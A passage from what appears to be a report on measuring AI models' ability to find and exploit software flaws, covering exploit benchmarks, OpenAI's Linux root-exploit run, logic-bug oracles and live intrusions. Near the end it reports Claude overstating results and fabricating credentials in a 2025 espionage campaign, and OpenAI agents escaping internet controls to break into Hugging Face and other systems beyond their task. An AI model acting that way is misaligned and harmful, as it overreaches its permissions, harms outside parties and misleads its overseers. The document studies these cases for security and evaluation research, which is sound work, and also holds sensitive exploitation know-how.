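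In the main test, each agent had one two-hour attempt per task, and Mythos Preview captured 226 flags. A correct flag is strong evidence that the agent broke through the protection around it, but it doesn't show which flaw the agent used. Real programs often contain several flaws, and some are easier to exploit than the one in the task. Wang and colleagues therefore had a second AI agent read the record of each successful attempt and judge whether it relied on the intended flaw. The second agent judged that 157 of the 226 did.

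| Model | Flags captured | Through the intended flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |

Most of the other 69 flags probably reflect real ability. Wang and colleagues read some of the records and found that agents often noticed a more useful bug near the intended one and switched to it. Less often, an agent decided that the intended bug was hopeless and searched for a new one, in a few cases by fuzzing. Either route would serve an attacker just as well. But in nearly a third of Mythos Preview's successes, the flag alone would mislead a maintainer who wants to know how urgently to fix a particular bug.

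The judge can be wrong, however, so two of the researchers labelled 58 successful attempts by hand to measure its accuracy. A judge based on GPT-5.5 matched their labels on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched on 56. In both mismatches, Claude accepted an exploit that used an unrelated bug. Both judges assessed the attempts by most models, and people settled the disagreements. But Anthropic ran the trials of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and only Claude judged those.

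Claude wrongly accepted two of the 28 hand-labelled attempts that used an unrelated bug, or about 7%. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would actually have used an unrelated bug. Two mistakes are too few for a precise estimate, but an error of this size would still leave Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5.

The two benchmarks also differ in what counts as running code. In ExploitGym's V8 tasks, a small helper program with special privileges reads the flag, and the check accepts any route to that program. Lee and Brumley argue that these can include routes that would not exist in a real browser, such as a leftover debugging feature. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by removing V8's convenience functions for reading files and running commands. ExploitBench's test is stricter, but it works only for V8 and rejects some genuine exploits that take a different final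 step.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

Both benchmarks start from known flaws. In October 2026, OpenAI ran a system that also had to find the flaws, in the Linux kernel. Its goal was to get from an ordinary user's account to root, the administrator account that controls a Linux machine. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber.

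*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes several groups of agents that worked in sequence. The counts below come from Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), except the size of the search area, which comes from OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026).

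| Stage | What remained | What the stage filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| Scouts choose code to examine | 2.8 million lines | the 93% of the kernel that looked less promising |
| Analysts read that code | 2,308 suspected flaws | code with no suspicious logic |
| Triage agents test each suspicion in a virtual machine | 1,724 reproduced flaws | 584 suspicions that they could not reproduce |
| Exploit agents try to gain root | 1,169 working exploits | flaws that they could not turn into root access |
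| OpenAI compares the exploits and the repairs they need | 948 distinct flaws | 221 exploits for flaws already counted |

About 75% of the suspicions passed triage, a high share for claims based on reading code. Some of the 584 failures may also be real bugs, since kernel bugs that depend on timing are hard to trigger. For 291 flaws, the agents showed that an attacker could extract information from the kernel, which is useful but does not by itself give root access.

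Exploit agents passed their stage only if their exploit gave an ordinary user root access in a virtual machine running a standard Linux distribution with its usual defences switched on. A persuasive report was not enough. Exploits could also pass by using methods that nobody had anticipated. OpenAI examined 166 of the exploits and found at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted, but it has not published the details.

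The run cost $1.21 million, including the searching, failed attempts and proposed repairs, or about $1,279 for each of the 948 flaws. In July, OpenAI had spent $513,690 on a similar run with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 166 flaws, at about $3,100 each. The October run found about 2.4 times as many flaws per dollar, even though developers had spent three more months repairing the kernel. Hacking contests pay between $20,000 and $70,000 for one exploit of this kind, according to OpenNET.

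The system drafted a repair for each flaw, but OpenAI's researchers still had to review the drafts before sending them to the kernel's maintainers, starting with the most serious flaws. By the end of the ten days of running and analysis, 61 of the flaws had repairs in the kernel, another 43 had repairs in preparation, and developers were discussing 299 in public. The other 545, more than half, were in none of these groups. Some of the progress came from developers who had found the same flaws independently.

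The maintainers, whom OpenAI describes as moving quickly, were already busy. TechSpot (2026) reported in September that the number of catalogued vulnerabilities fixed per kernel release had risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000. Proof of root access helps maintainers decide which reports to read first, but it does not reduce the work of checking the fix.

### What laboratory tests leave out

Mythos Preview achieved its 157 successes in ExploitGym with standard defences switched off. One of these defences places a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker doesn't know where to find them. Wang and colleagues reran the successful tasks with defences on. Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21 and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The other four models' totals fell to zero. The GPT-5.4 V8 exploit that began with a crash in a debugging build also stopped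 working.

Whether a flaw is exploitable depends on the machine as well as on the faulty code. ExploitBench and OpenAI left the usual defences on, but stronger ones exist. Google's kernelCTF contest uses a hardened set-up that exposes less of the kernel to an attacker. OpenNET reports that 21 of OpenAI's root exploits, about 2% of the 948, worked in that set-up. Contestants had demonstrated a similar number there, 26, in all of 2026.

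Controlling one program may also be only part of an attack. Cheng and colleagues compare running code in V8 to controlling a single browser tab. An attacker must get past further barriers to reach the rest of the computer. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview has done this in at least one case by combining four vulnerabilities.

The benchmarks also give the agent information about the bug. ExploitGym supplies an input that triggers it, and ExploitBench supplies the repair, which shows where the mistake was. This is realistic for attacks on people who haven't installed an update, since anyone can read the repair of an open-source program. But the results are weak evidence of how well a model would exploit a bug it had to find first, which OpenAI's run did test.

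In both benchmarks, the agent has the exact program it must attack and knows how the grader will start it. This matters most for the kernel, where a different version or setting can require a different exploit. Someone attacking a company's server may have to work out what is running there, which the section on full intrusions covers.

Retries also make the scores look better. An agent in ExploitGym can reset the target after a failed attempt, and ExploitBench counts the best of three runs. Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 bugs, with a median of two successful runs out of three per bug.

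On a real system, a failed attempt may crash the service or alert its owner, and Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one try. But attackers can practise on a private copy of any software they can obtain, so unlimited retries are realistic only while they are developing an exploit. ExploitBench partly accounts for the limited tries in a real attack by requiring the exploit to work in all three rounds.

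Other test conditions make the scores too low. ExploitGym gave agents no specialised exploitation tools and stopped them after two hours. In a separate test with a six-hour limit, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. All the models' runs combined, including the longer ones, solved 239 tasks, while the best single model solved 157 in two hours.

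The scores also come from models whose developers had switched off the usual safeguards for approved research. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 completed no exploits, and in 88.2% of cases the filters blocked it before it used any tools.

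## Logic flaws, which rarely cause a crash

The function below decides whether someone may log in. It compares the access code that the person typed with the one on file.

```c
int may_log_in(const char *typed, const char *stored) {
    return strncmp(typed, stored, strlen(typed)) == 0;
}
```

The third argument of `strncmp` sets the maximum number of characters to compare, and the programmer passed the length of the typed code instead of the stored code. If the stored code is "Alexandra", the check also accepts "Alex" and "A". It even accepts an empty field, because `strncmp` always returns a match when the maximum is zero.

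The function doesn't crash, and `strncmp` never reads past the end of either string here, so ASan reports nothing. Coverage feedback doesn't help either, because the account's owner and an intruder run the same line and both get 1, which is the wrong result for the intruder. A logic flaw is behaviour that breaks an invariant that appears nowhere in the code. Here, the function breaks the invariant that only the complete access code should open the account.

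### Why intended behaviour is hard to check

Judging an output automatically requires knowing what the program should have done, which software testers call the oracle problem. In *Testing code when you don't know the right answer*, Leth (2026) encountered this problem with a program that reads a food diary and lists the foods that may be causing the diary writer's symptoms. Neither the writer nor the developer knows which foods belong on the list.

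A common response is approval testing, in which a person approves the program's current output and any later run that produces different output fails. Leth objects that this only preserves the current output, which may be wrong. An approval test of `may_log_in` could record that "Alex" gets in, and then fail when someone fixes that bug. Leth instead invented diaries around a food chosen in advance and checked whether the program named that food.

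In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) separates universal properties, such as memory safety, from rules that belong to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Because such rules vary, the same behaviour can be correct in one program and a serious flaw in another. For example, a help-desk tool may let staff open any customer's account, but a bank's website must not let one customer open another's.

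Many of these rules are unwritten, but names, comments, tests and documentation contain hints. For example, anyone who reads the name `may_log_in` can guess roughly what the function should do. A language model can too, which is a large part of why AI can search for logic flaws. But the model may assume a rule that the developers never intended, or it may infer the rule from the faulty code and treat the fault as intended behavior.

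### Partial substitutes

An assertion makes a program crash when a rule its developers specified is broken. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes a flaw in one of the compilers inside Chrome's V8 engine. The compiler stores the number of inputs to each operation in a 16-bit field, which can't hold more than 65,535. Two branch tables with 33,000 entries each, all leading to the same place, create an operation with 66,000 inputs, and the field then holds 464. V8's developers had written an assertion that fails when the number doesn't fit, so a debugging build stops at the mistake. Ordinary releases leave the assertion out, so later stages of the compiler use the wrong count, which can lead to an out-of-bounds array access.

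Developers write assertions only for the rules they think of. Code-Augur, described in *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, uses a language model to infer further rules and add them to the source code as assertions. One such rule requires two parts of a program to agree on the number of channels. A fuzzer then tries to break the assertions, using progress towards breaking one as its reward. On two benchmarks, one drawn from DARPA's contest, Code-Augur found 34% to 370% more bugs than other AI systems, including the contest's winner.

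An assertion written by a model may fail only because the assertion itself is wrong, so Code-Augur sends each failure to triage. If a rule is important enough, people can write a more dependable check for it themselves. Drescher (2026) does this in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* for site isolation, the browser defence that keeps pages from different websites apart.

If two programs should do the same job, a tester can run both on the same input and look for differences. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) recommends checking a fast algorithm against a slow, simple one. The post's example comes from a Rust library for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The pattern `.abb|b` matches a single "b", or "abb" with any one character before it. Given the text "zabb", an older version of the library returned "b", although the whole text matches.

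Another programmer's general-purpose fuzzer had missed this bug because it had no correct answers to compare the library's output with. matklad then wrote a small fuzzer for the library, and it found a different bug in the same version before finding this one. matklad calls finding this bug a very weak argument, because someone who already knows about a bug can design a fuzzer to find it, but the fuzzer had not been designed with knowledge of the other bug.

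Comparing two programs misses mistakes that both contain, and it raises false alarms where the programs may legitimately differ. For example, C leaves the result of some operations undefined, so two correct compilers can turn the same code into programs that behave differently. Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, avoid this by using a generator whose random test programs never contain such operations. Most business software has no second version to compare with.

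Sometimes a tester knows how outputs should relate to each other without knowing what any one of them should be. For example, decompressing a compressed file must return the original, and sorting a list twice must give the same result as sorting it once. The AI agent that Anthropic used on Python libraries worked out relations like these from the code and its documentation, then tested for counterexamples. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of the agent's bug reports were valid, as were 86% of those it ranked highest. Anthropic had three expert reviewers check the bugs, which took an average of one hour per bug.

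A wrong relation causes false alarms. For example, reordering additions never changes the sum of whole numbers, but it can change the sum of decimals because computers round them, so a test that requires exact equality can fail on correct code. A test can also miss a fault even when its relation is correct. If a compressor and its decompressor both swap the same two bytes, every file comes back intact and the test passes, even though other programs can't read the compressed version.

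Planted secrets, which some exploit graders use, also work for websites. The tester puts a secret where only an authorised user should be able to read it. To test `may_log_in`, the tester would put a random string in one account and accept any attempt that retrieves it without the full access code. XBOW, a company whose AI agents look for flaws in web applications, hides such strings, called canaries, in test copies of the software.

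The tester still has to know who is allowed to read which data. If every customer can legitimately see the field that holds the secret, an agent can pass without finding a flaw. The method also misses attacks that reveal nothing, such as canceling someone else's order.

*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026), a system built for many kinds of web flaw, writes a separate test for each suspected flaw. It first filters the code. In the encryption library OpenSSL, it reduced 15,232 functions to 390 that outside input can reach, and then to 49 that looked exposed to attack. A model then plays a remote attacker who has only a browser and no administrator's password, and it must describe harm to someone other than the attacker. If the attack still seems plausible, another model writes a script to test it and a container to run the script in.

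A "confirmed" result here is weaker evidence than a retrieved canary because the model writes both the attack and the test environment, so the flaw may exist only in its reconstruction of the application. Korda and Evron also exclude complex logic errors from the system's scope, since finding them requires reasoning about what the program should do.

### Profit as a check on smart contracts

Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer digital money on a blockchain. Most of their vulnerabilities are logic flaws, according to Anthropic, but the result of an attack is easy to measure because the attacker ends up with more money. SCONE-bench, which Anthropic developed with outside partners, runs a contract in a local simulation and scores an agent by the simulated revenue it makes from finding a flaw and taking the funds.

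Cheng and colleagues ran an updated version with 12 exploits that became public after January 1, 2026, too late for any of the tested models to have learned them in training. Each model had eight attempts per contract. Mythos Preview took $35 million in total, at the exchange rates on the days of the real attacks, which was about 75% ($15 million) more than the next-best model. It was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts, which accounts for most of its lead.

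Dollar totals are a poor measure of skill because one contract that held a lot of money can outweigh several harder ones. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the revenue of Anthropic's models since Claude Opus 4.5 has doubled about every 0.7 months. That trend is based on a dozen contracts, so one new success can change it substantially.

Profit is also an incomplete check. It misses flaws that let an attacker freeze or destroy other people's money without gaining any. It can accept a gain that breaks no rule, such as buying a token on one exchange and selling it for more on another. SCONE-bench reduces the second problem by using contracts that attackers have exploited, but an open-ended search would have to distinguish theft from legitimate trading.

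### Anthropic's test on 21 past bugs

Each of these substitutes checks one kind of rule. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2, 2026) tested how well AI can find logic flaws when it has to work out the rules itself. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the researchers collected 21 bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, three from the compression tool zstd and one from another, Brotli.

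The model received the source code from before the repair and never saw the repair. In "blind" trials it had to infer the invariant from the code, while in "informed" trials the researchers supplied the invariant. They tried four methods:

- **Agentic code review.** The model reads the code, forms suspicions and tests them.
- **Informal correctness proofs.** The model tries to argue that the code always obeys its rules, and a step that fails may point to a bug. No program checks the argument, unlike the proofs that Anthropic published in October.
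- **Fuzzing with a model's help.** The model supplies the checks, and a fuzzer looks for inputs that fail them.
- **Symbolic execution directed by a model.** An engine treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and calculates which values would lead to a forbidden result.

Each method had three runs per bug, and one success in three was enough. These are the results for Claude Mythos 5:

| Method | Found from source code alone | Found with the invariant supplied |
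|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution overstates the method's contribution, because the model found them while reading the source code and the engine confirmed only two. Every successful method relied mainly on the model's reading of the code.

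It is more surprising that fuzzing succeeded only once, because in the informed trials it had a rule to check. There is evidently a second reason fuzzers miss these bugs, perhaps that triggering them takes unusual inputs, like the frame with 65,536 slices in FFmpeg. Supplying an oracle would therefore not be enough to make logic flaws easy to find by brute-force search.

With the invariant, the two reading methods found many more bugs, nine more for code review and 13 more for informal proofs. Part of this gain probably has nothing to do with supplying the missing oracle, because a rule about how a decoder must treat damaged images also points the model to the relevant part of the code, much as CyberGym's short descriptions do. A third set of trials could separate the two effects by giving the model the name of the faulty function but not the rule. In the blind trials, code review found three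 more bugs than informal proofs, which is too small a gap to show that it is the better method.

Like CyberGym's grader, this one ran each input on the old and the repaired version of the program, but it counted an input as a success if the outputs or return values differed. It would accept the input "Alex" for `may_log_in`, because the faulty function returns 1 and a repaired one returns 0. The developers decided which answer was right when they wrote the repair, so the grader only has to compare the two results. This method doesn't work in a search for unknown bugs, because there is no repaired version to compare with.

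The researchers assumed that a successful input meant the model had understood the broken rule. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, so some could have succeeded by luck. But the grader scored them only after the run ended, so the model couldn't use the scores to search by trial and error. Fuzzing also found nothing in the blind trials, which suggests lucky inputs were rare.

The study then compared nine models on blind code review. Most of the scores below come from Pogorelec, and the score for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026).

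| Model | Bugs found, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 |

The rise from 1 to 15 is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the top three could be. Memorization may explain some of the rise. Antipov reports that when the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it any code, newer models recalled some of them. A newer model's training data is more likely to include both a bug and its fix.

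The runs also uncovered 316 other bugs in the old versions of these programs. Developers had already fixed or recorded 189 of them (60%). This is useful evidence of precision, because nobody had selected these bugs for the test and the developers had judged them independently. Anthropic is reporting the other 127 to the developers, who will decide their status.

### The new bugs and how people confirmed them

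Anthropic also used code review and informal proofs on current software. Code review found a flaw in a macOS helper program that runs with administrator rights for Finder, the Mac's file manager. According to Antipov, the flaw let any local user change who owned system files and so take control of the machine. New hardware memory protections don't stop such an attack, because it involves no memory error. Apple attributed the flaw to a race condition and fixed it in macOS Tahoe 26.6, released on July 27 (Apple, *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6*, 2026).

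Code review found another flaw in Caliptra, an open-source hardware module that checks a chip's firmware before the chip runs it. Each step worked correctly by itself, but an attacker could swap the firmware after the check and before loading. Caliptra's developers have fixed the flaw.

Informal proofs produced more than 100 findings in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier. This component examines small programs that users ask the kernel to run and should reject any that could access memory illegally. It is unrelated to the verifiers discussed elsewhere in this report. One of the bugs dates from 2020 and let an ordinary user gain higher privileges. The eBPF verifier correctly treated a certain address as nonzero, but applied this to a comparison that looks at only 32 of the address's 64 bits. Those 32 bits can all be zero even when the full address is not, so the eBPF verifier allowed a dangerous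 read.

Antipov writes that the kernel's developers received all of these reports and have been releasing fixes for several months. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline* (2026) lists a series of fixes to the eBPF verifier in early September, including some for pointer comparisons and 32-bit branches. Some of these fixes may have come from other people's reports.

The Rust compiler yielded several dozen bugs, and one shows how confirmation worked. Rust is meant to prevent code without the "unsafe" label from ever touching freed memory. Asked to prove that this holds, Claude found a five-line program that violates the rule. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the program takes a reference to an array element while the calculation of the element's position frees the inner array. The compiler should reject this but accepts it. Miri, a tool that runs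 Rust programs and checks their memory accesses, reports a use-after-free.

Nicholas Carlini, one of the study's four researchers, is not a Rust expert and showed the example to Rust developers before filing it on August 4. Others then traced the fault to a version of the compiler from April 2019. The issue was still open on December 3, and a contributor was working on a fix. Anthropic calls the Rust findings bugs, not security vulnerabilities in the usual sense, because a programmer would have to write the odd code that triggers them.

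In the Rust case, a memory check confirmed a logic flaw. The compiler accepted a program that made an illegal memory access, though the compiler itself made none. The same approach suits the eBPF verifier, which should also reject programs that misuse memory. The developers of both tools had stated an invariant in advance, and violating it can lead to a memory error that a machine can detect. That may be why these two targets produced far more findings than the others. Breaking a rule about who may approve a refund causes no such error.

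Even for Rust, Carlini still has a batch of candidates waiting for experts to check them, because sending them all at once could flood the project with poor reports.

### Finding and confirming

This evidence could mean that AI search can't find most logic flaws without an oracle. It could also mean that the search still works largely as before but more of the effort goes into confirming suspected flaws, while better models make fewer wrong guesses.

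Mythos Preview's results favour the second reading, though outsiders can check few of them. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that the model had found ways to bypass login checks in web applications and weaknesses in widely used cryptography libraries. Some of the cryptographic weaknesses could let an attacker forge the certificates that identify a website. They acknowledged that they had no check for such bugs as reliable as ASan, which is near-perfect for memory errors. Memory errors are easier to confirm and fix, so they appeared first among the published findings, which probably made the model look more specialised in them than it was.

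Claude Mythos's severity ratings are less reliable than its fault detection. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes 27 findings, of which 13 were rated too severe and one not severe enough. Anthropic's contractors had agreed with the model's ratings far more often, so the measured reliability depends on who checks them.

A stronger general model may also do worse on a particular kind of logic flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested how well models find flaws that let a user open another person's record by changing an identifier in a request. Mythos ranked in the upper half for precision but 15th of 17 for the share of known flaws it found. An earlier Claude model had the same precision and found 69% more of the known flaws. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, could run Mythos only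 inside Anthropic's security software, so the ranking may reflect that software as much as the model.

If an expert spends one hour checking each report, the Python agent's 56% precision means about 1.8 hours of work per valid bug, which is manageable. But with no sanitizer to discard wrong guesses, the model itself has to remove most of them before a person sees the list, so running a weak model thousands of times is no longer an efficient way to find bugs.

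Justin Lebar, a compiler engineer, spent about a week in May 2026 using AI to look for miscompilations, in which a compiler silently produces a program that does the wrong thing. In an update to *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) a few days later, Lebar reported that a new Claude model and a new working mode were much better at filtering out minor bugs. The cost per bug of medium or high severity fell to perhaps a fifth of its earlier level, though Lebar gives this estimate "very large error bars".

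Past bugs can supply some of the missing rules. When developers fix a bug, they confirm that a certain pattern is a mistake, and an agent can look for the same mistake elsewhere. Park and Yun built a system called AFuzz on this idea. AFuzz found the V8 flaw with 66,000 inputs by working from an earlier bug, which Google's Big Sleep had found in a different V8 compiler. In both, V8 tried to fit too large a count into 16 bits. The earlier bug needed a JavaScript function with some 65,000 variables, but the new one needed WebAssembly, a different language, so a fuzzer that mutates the old test case would not find it.

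In about a month, AFuzz worked through some 750 of 3,146 past bugs and found 40 bugs in V8, three of them duplicates. Four of the 40 earned bounties totaling $35,000. Also starting from V8's past bugs, it found another 19 in the JavaScript engines of Firefox and Safari. V8 is among the most heavily tested programs, so AI can find bugs in mature code without a general oracle. But AFuzz tries to confirm suspected bugs by running code, and many flaws in a JavaScript engine eventually corrupt memory. Its success is weaker evidence that AI can find flaws in software where they don't. AFuzz also needs a public record of past bugs, which closed-source software usually lacks.

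Confirming a logic flaw is easier for people who own the code. WorkOS's *A prompt that finds deep logic bugs* (2026) describes how the company ran a carefully refined prompt on its own software and found serious logic flaws that automated tools and human reviewers had missed. Tracing such flaws would normally take an experienced researcher days. The company's staff could investigate each one knowing what the software should do, while an outsider would have to ask. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, Keles (2026) describes filing more than 500 bug reports in a month, after personally sorting as many as possible, and still wondering whether bugs that billions of users had never encountered were important.

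On balance, the second reading fits better. Models went from finding 1 of the 21 past bugs to finding 15 without anyone supplying an oracle, and that is a large improvement even if they remembered several of the bugs from training. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) likewise identifies verification, triage and repair as the bottleneck, though the company sells the models that find the bugs. The first reading still holds for brute-force methods, which found almost nothing, and for flaws that break a rule nobody has written down.

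Developers can reduce that last group by writing their rules down. When given the invariants, Mythos 5 found all 21 bugs. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives an example from a blockchain, where any transaction that the network accepts must be able to pay its fees when it runs. The rule fits in one sentence, but proving that a model of the system obeys it took four person-weeks in July 2025. The company thinks AI agents could now do more than 95% of that proof. The design also contains an exception that lets some accounts spend from the balance reserved for fees. An agent that knew only the general rule might report this as a flaw, and a designer would have to explain that the exception is deliberate.

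## Full intrusions, where success is confirmed on a live target

An intrusion is an attack on someone else's running system, carried from first access to the attacker's goal. It may use a memory error or a logic flaw, but a stolen password is often enough. The attack has to work on the owner's machines, with the owner's settings, possibly while the owner is watching. The *SoK* by Lbath and colleagues, which grades AI systems on finding, proving and repairing vulnerabilities, leaves intrusion out because there is "no comparable check of correctness".

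### The five properties on a live network

| Property of a cheap check | Crash check on a private copy | Intrusion into a live network |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | a script reads the exit code | a script can test a password, but a person may have to judge the stolen data |
| Fast | seconds | seconds for some steps, weeks for others |
| Repeatable | the same input usually gives the same result | the owner changes passwords, installs updates and moves data |
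| Harmless to run | a failed try wastes computing time | a failed try may raise an alarm or break something |
| Hard to satisfy by accident | a correct program stays out of forbidden memory | defenders plant false successes on purpose |

Attempts on a live target are neither repeatable nor harmless. An attacker can't copy a company's whole network, with its passwords and half-installed updates, or reset it after a mistake. Even a failed login can leave a record. If an attempt crashes a server, an engineer may investigate, and the restart may close the attacker's way in. By contrast, Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes agents that built more than 40 exploits for one flaw in a JavaScript interpreter, where a failed attempt used only computing time.

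Feedback from a live target is often incomplete. If a machine doesn't answer, it may be switched off, or a firewall may be blocking the attacker. Defenders also create false feedback with honeypots, which are decoy machines, accounts or files that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. An agent that logs in to a decoy machine sees what it would see after a real success, and the login alerts the defenders. ASan doesn't have this problem when it checks a program such as a video decoder, because the program's developers aren't trying to fool it.

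Many individual steps still give a quick and reliable signal. The attacker knows within a second whether a password works. A command that runs on a server usually returns some output, and an account with administrator rights can open files that other accounts can't.

An attacker gets no signal that they have stayed unnoticed, because defenders who have seen everything may be quietly watching to learn what the attacker wants. The value of stolen data is also hard to confirm. Telling next year's designs from an old draft that the company has since published takes knowledge of the company. An attacker who leaves a hidden way back in may find out only months later that it no longer works.

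### Ten steps at 90% each

Suppose an intrusion takes ten steps, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and a single failure ends the attack. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the attacker can instead see each failure and retry the step once without ending the attack, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole attack about 90% of the time.

The second try helps only if the attacker knows the first one failed. Suppose the attacker wouldn't notice a failure at two of the ten steps, for instance because the agent could copy the wrong files without realizing it. The attacker then gets a second try at only eight steps, and the chance of success is 0.99⁸ × 0.9², or about 75%. If failures at five steps would go unnoticed, the chance is 56%, and even unlimited retries at the other five can't raise it above 59%.

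Retries must also be harmless. Let *p* be the chance that one try at a step succeeds, and *d* the chance that a failed try leads the defenders to expel the attacker. If the attacker keeps trying until the step works or the defenders step in,

chance of completing the step = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

For an attack with ten such steps, the chance of completing all of them is:

| Success per try (*p*) | *d* = 0 | *d* = 10% | *d* = 50% | *d* = 100% |
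|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 58% | 35% |
| 50% | 100% | 39% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

On a live target, a low failure rate matters more than many attempts, because a failure can get the agent expelled. A search for crashes on a private copy corresponds to the column where *d* is zero, and there even an unreliable agent eventually succeeds. On a network where one failure in ten leads to expulsion, the unreliable agent's chance of success falls to 39%, while the reliable agent still succeeds 90% of the time.

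The model can overestimate or underestimate the chance that a real attack succeeds. An agent that has misunderstood a network may fail repeatedly for the same reason, so its tries are not independent. But networks often have several routes to the same goal, so one failed step may not end the attack.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the best-known account of unreliable feedback in a real attack. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it describes as Chinese state-sponsored using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

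The operators chose the targets and told Claude that it was helping legitimate security firms test their defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data. People approved the main transitions: from scouting to attack, from stealing credentials to using them, and from finding data to taking it. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

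Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers therefore had to validate every claimed result, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A false password is easier to catch than a supposed discovery that was already public. A single login attempt shows whether a password works, so software can rely on that result instead of the model's claim. *Revelio* treats crashes the same way, and the attackers' software confirmed some exploits by waiting for a signal from the target. On a live network, however, trying a wrong password may alert someone. There was no such test for the supposed discoveries, so someone had to know what was already public.

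Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports doubts about how autonomous the campaign was. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so its estimate of 80–90% may leave out human work done elsewhere. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the failed intrusions were due to Claude's false claims. Its account shows that the attackers had to check Claude's results, but not how much this slowed them.

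### OpenAI's agents in outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents completed an intrusion that nobody had told them to carry out. OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, the exploit benchmark described earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on their tasks bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and searched outside services for the answers. Their main target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

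Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and to a user of another service. According to Dubach, the Hugging Face campaign involved about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* reports that the agents correctly guessed that the systems were real.

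At most steps the agents could see whether they had gained access, but they could not tell whether they had reached their goal. Most of them already had the correct flag, the secret that ExploitGym asks for, but some had read that the published benchmark also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw. These agents assumed the flag was not enough and in many cases kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag, so the extra attacks did not affect their scores.

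The agents also couldn't tell a hard task from an impossible one. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those may have no solution. The 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised to share findings. The missing feedback seems to have made these agents more persistent.

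The agents also came into conflict because they shared one live target. One group complained on the message board that another group was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause. In a crash search, each agent has its own container, so one agent's attempt can't spoil another's.

Failed attempts had few consequences for the agents because OpenAI responded slowly, so *d* in the calculation above was low. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, but the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had entered Hugging Face until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

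Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that a language model sorting the company's security alerts connected the signs of the intrusion. Staff then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to separate real damage from decoy activity, which took hours instead of days. Defenders also have to confirm what an attack did, but they can take their time studying a complete log, while an attacker has to act on partial information.

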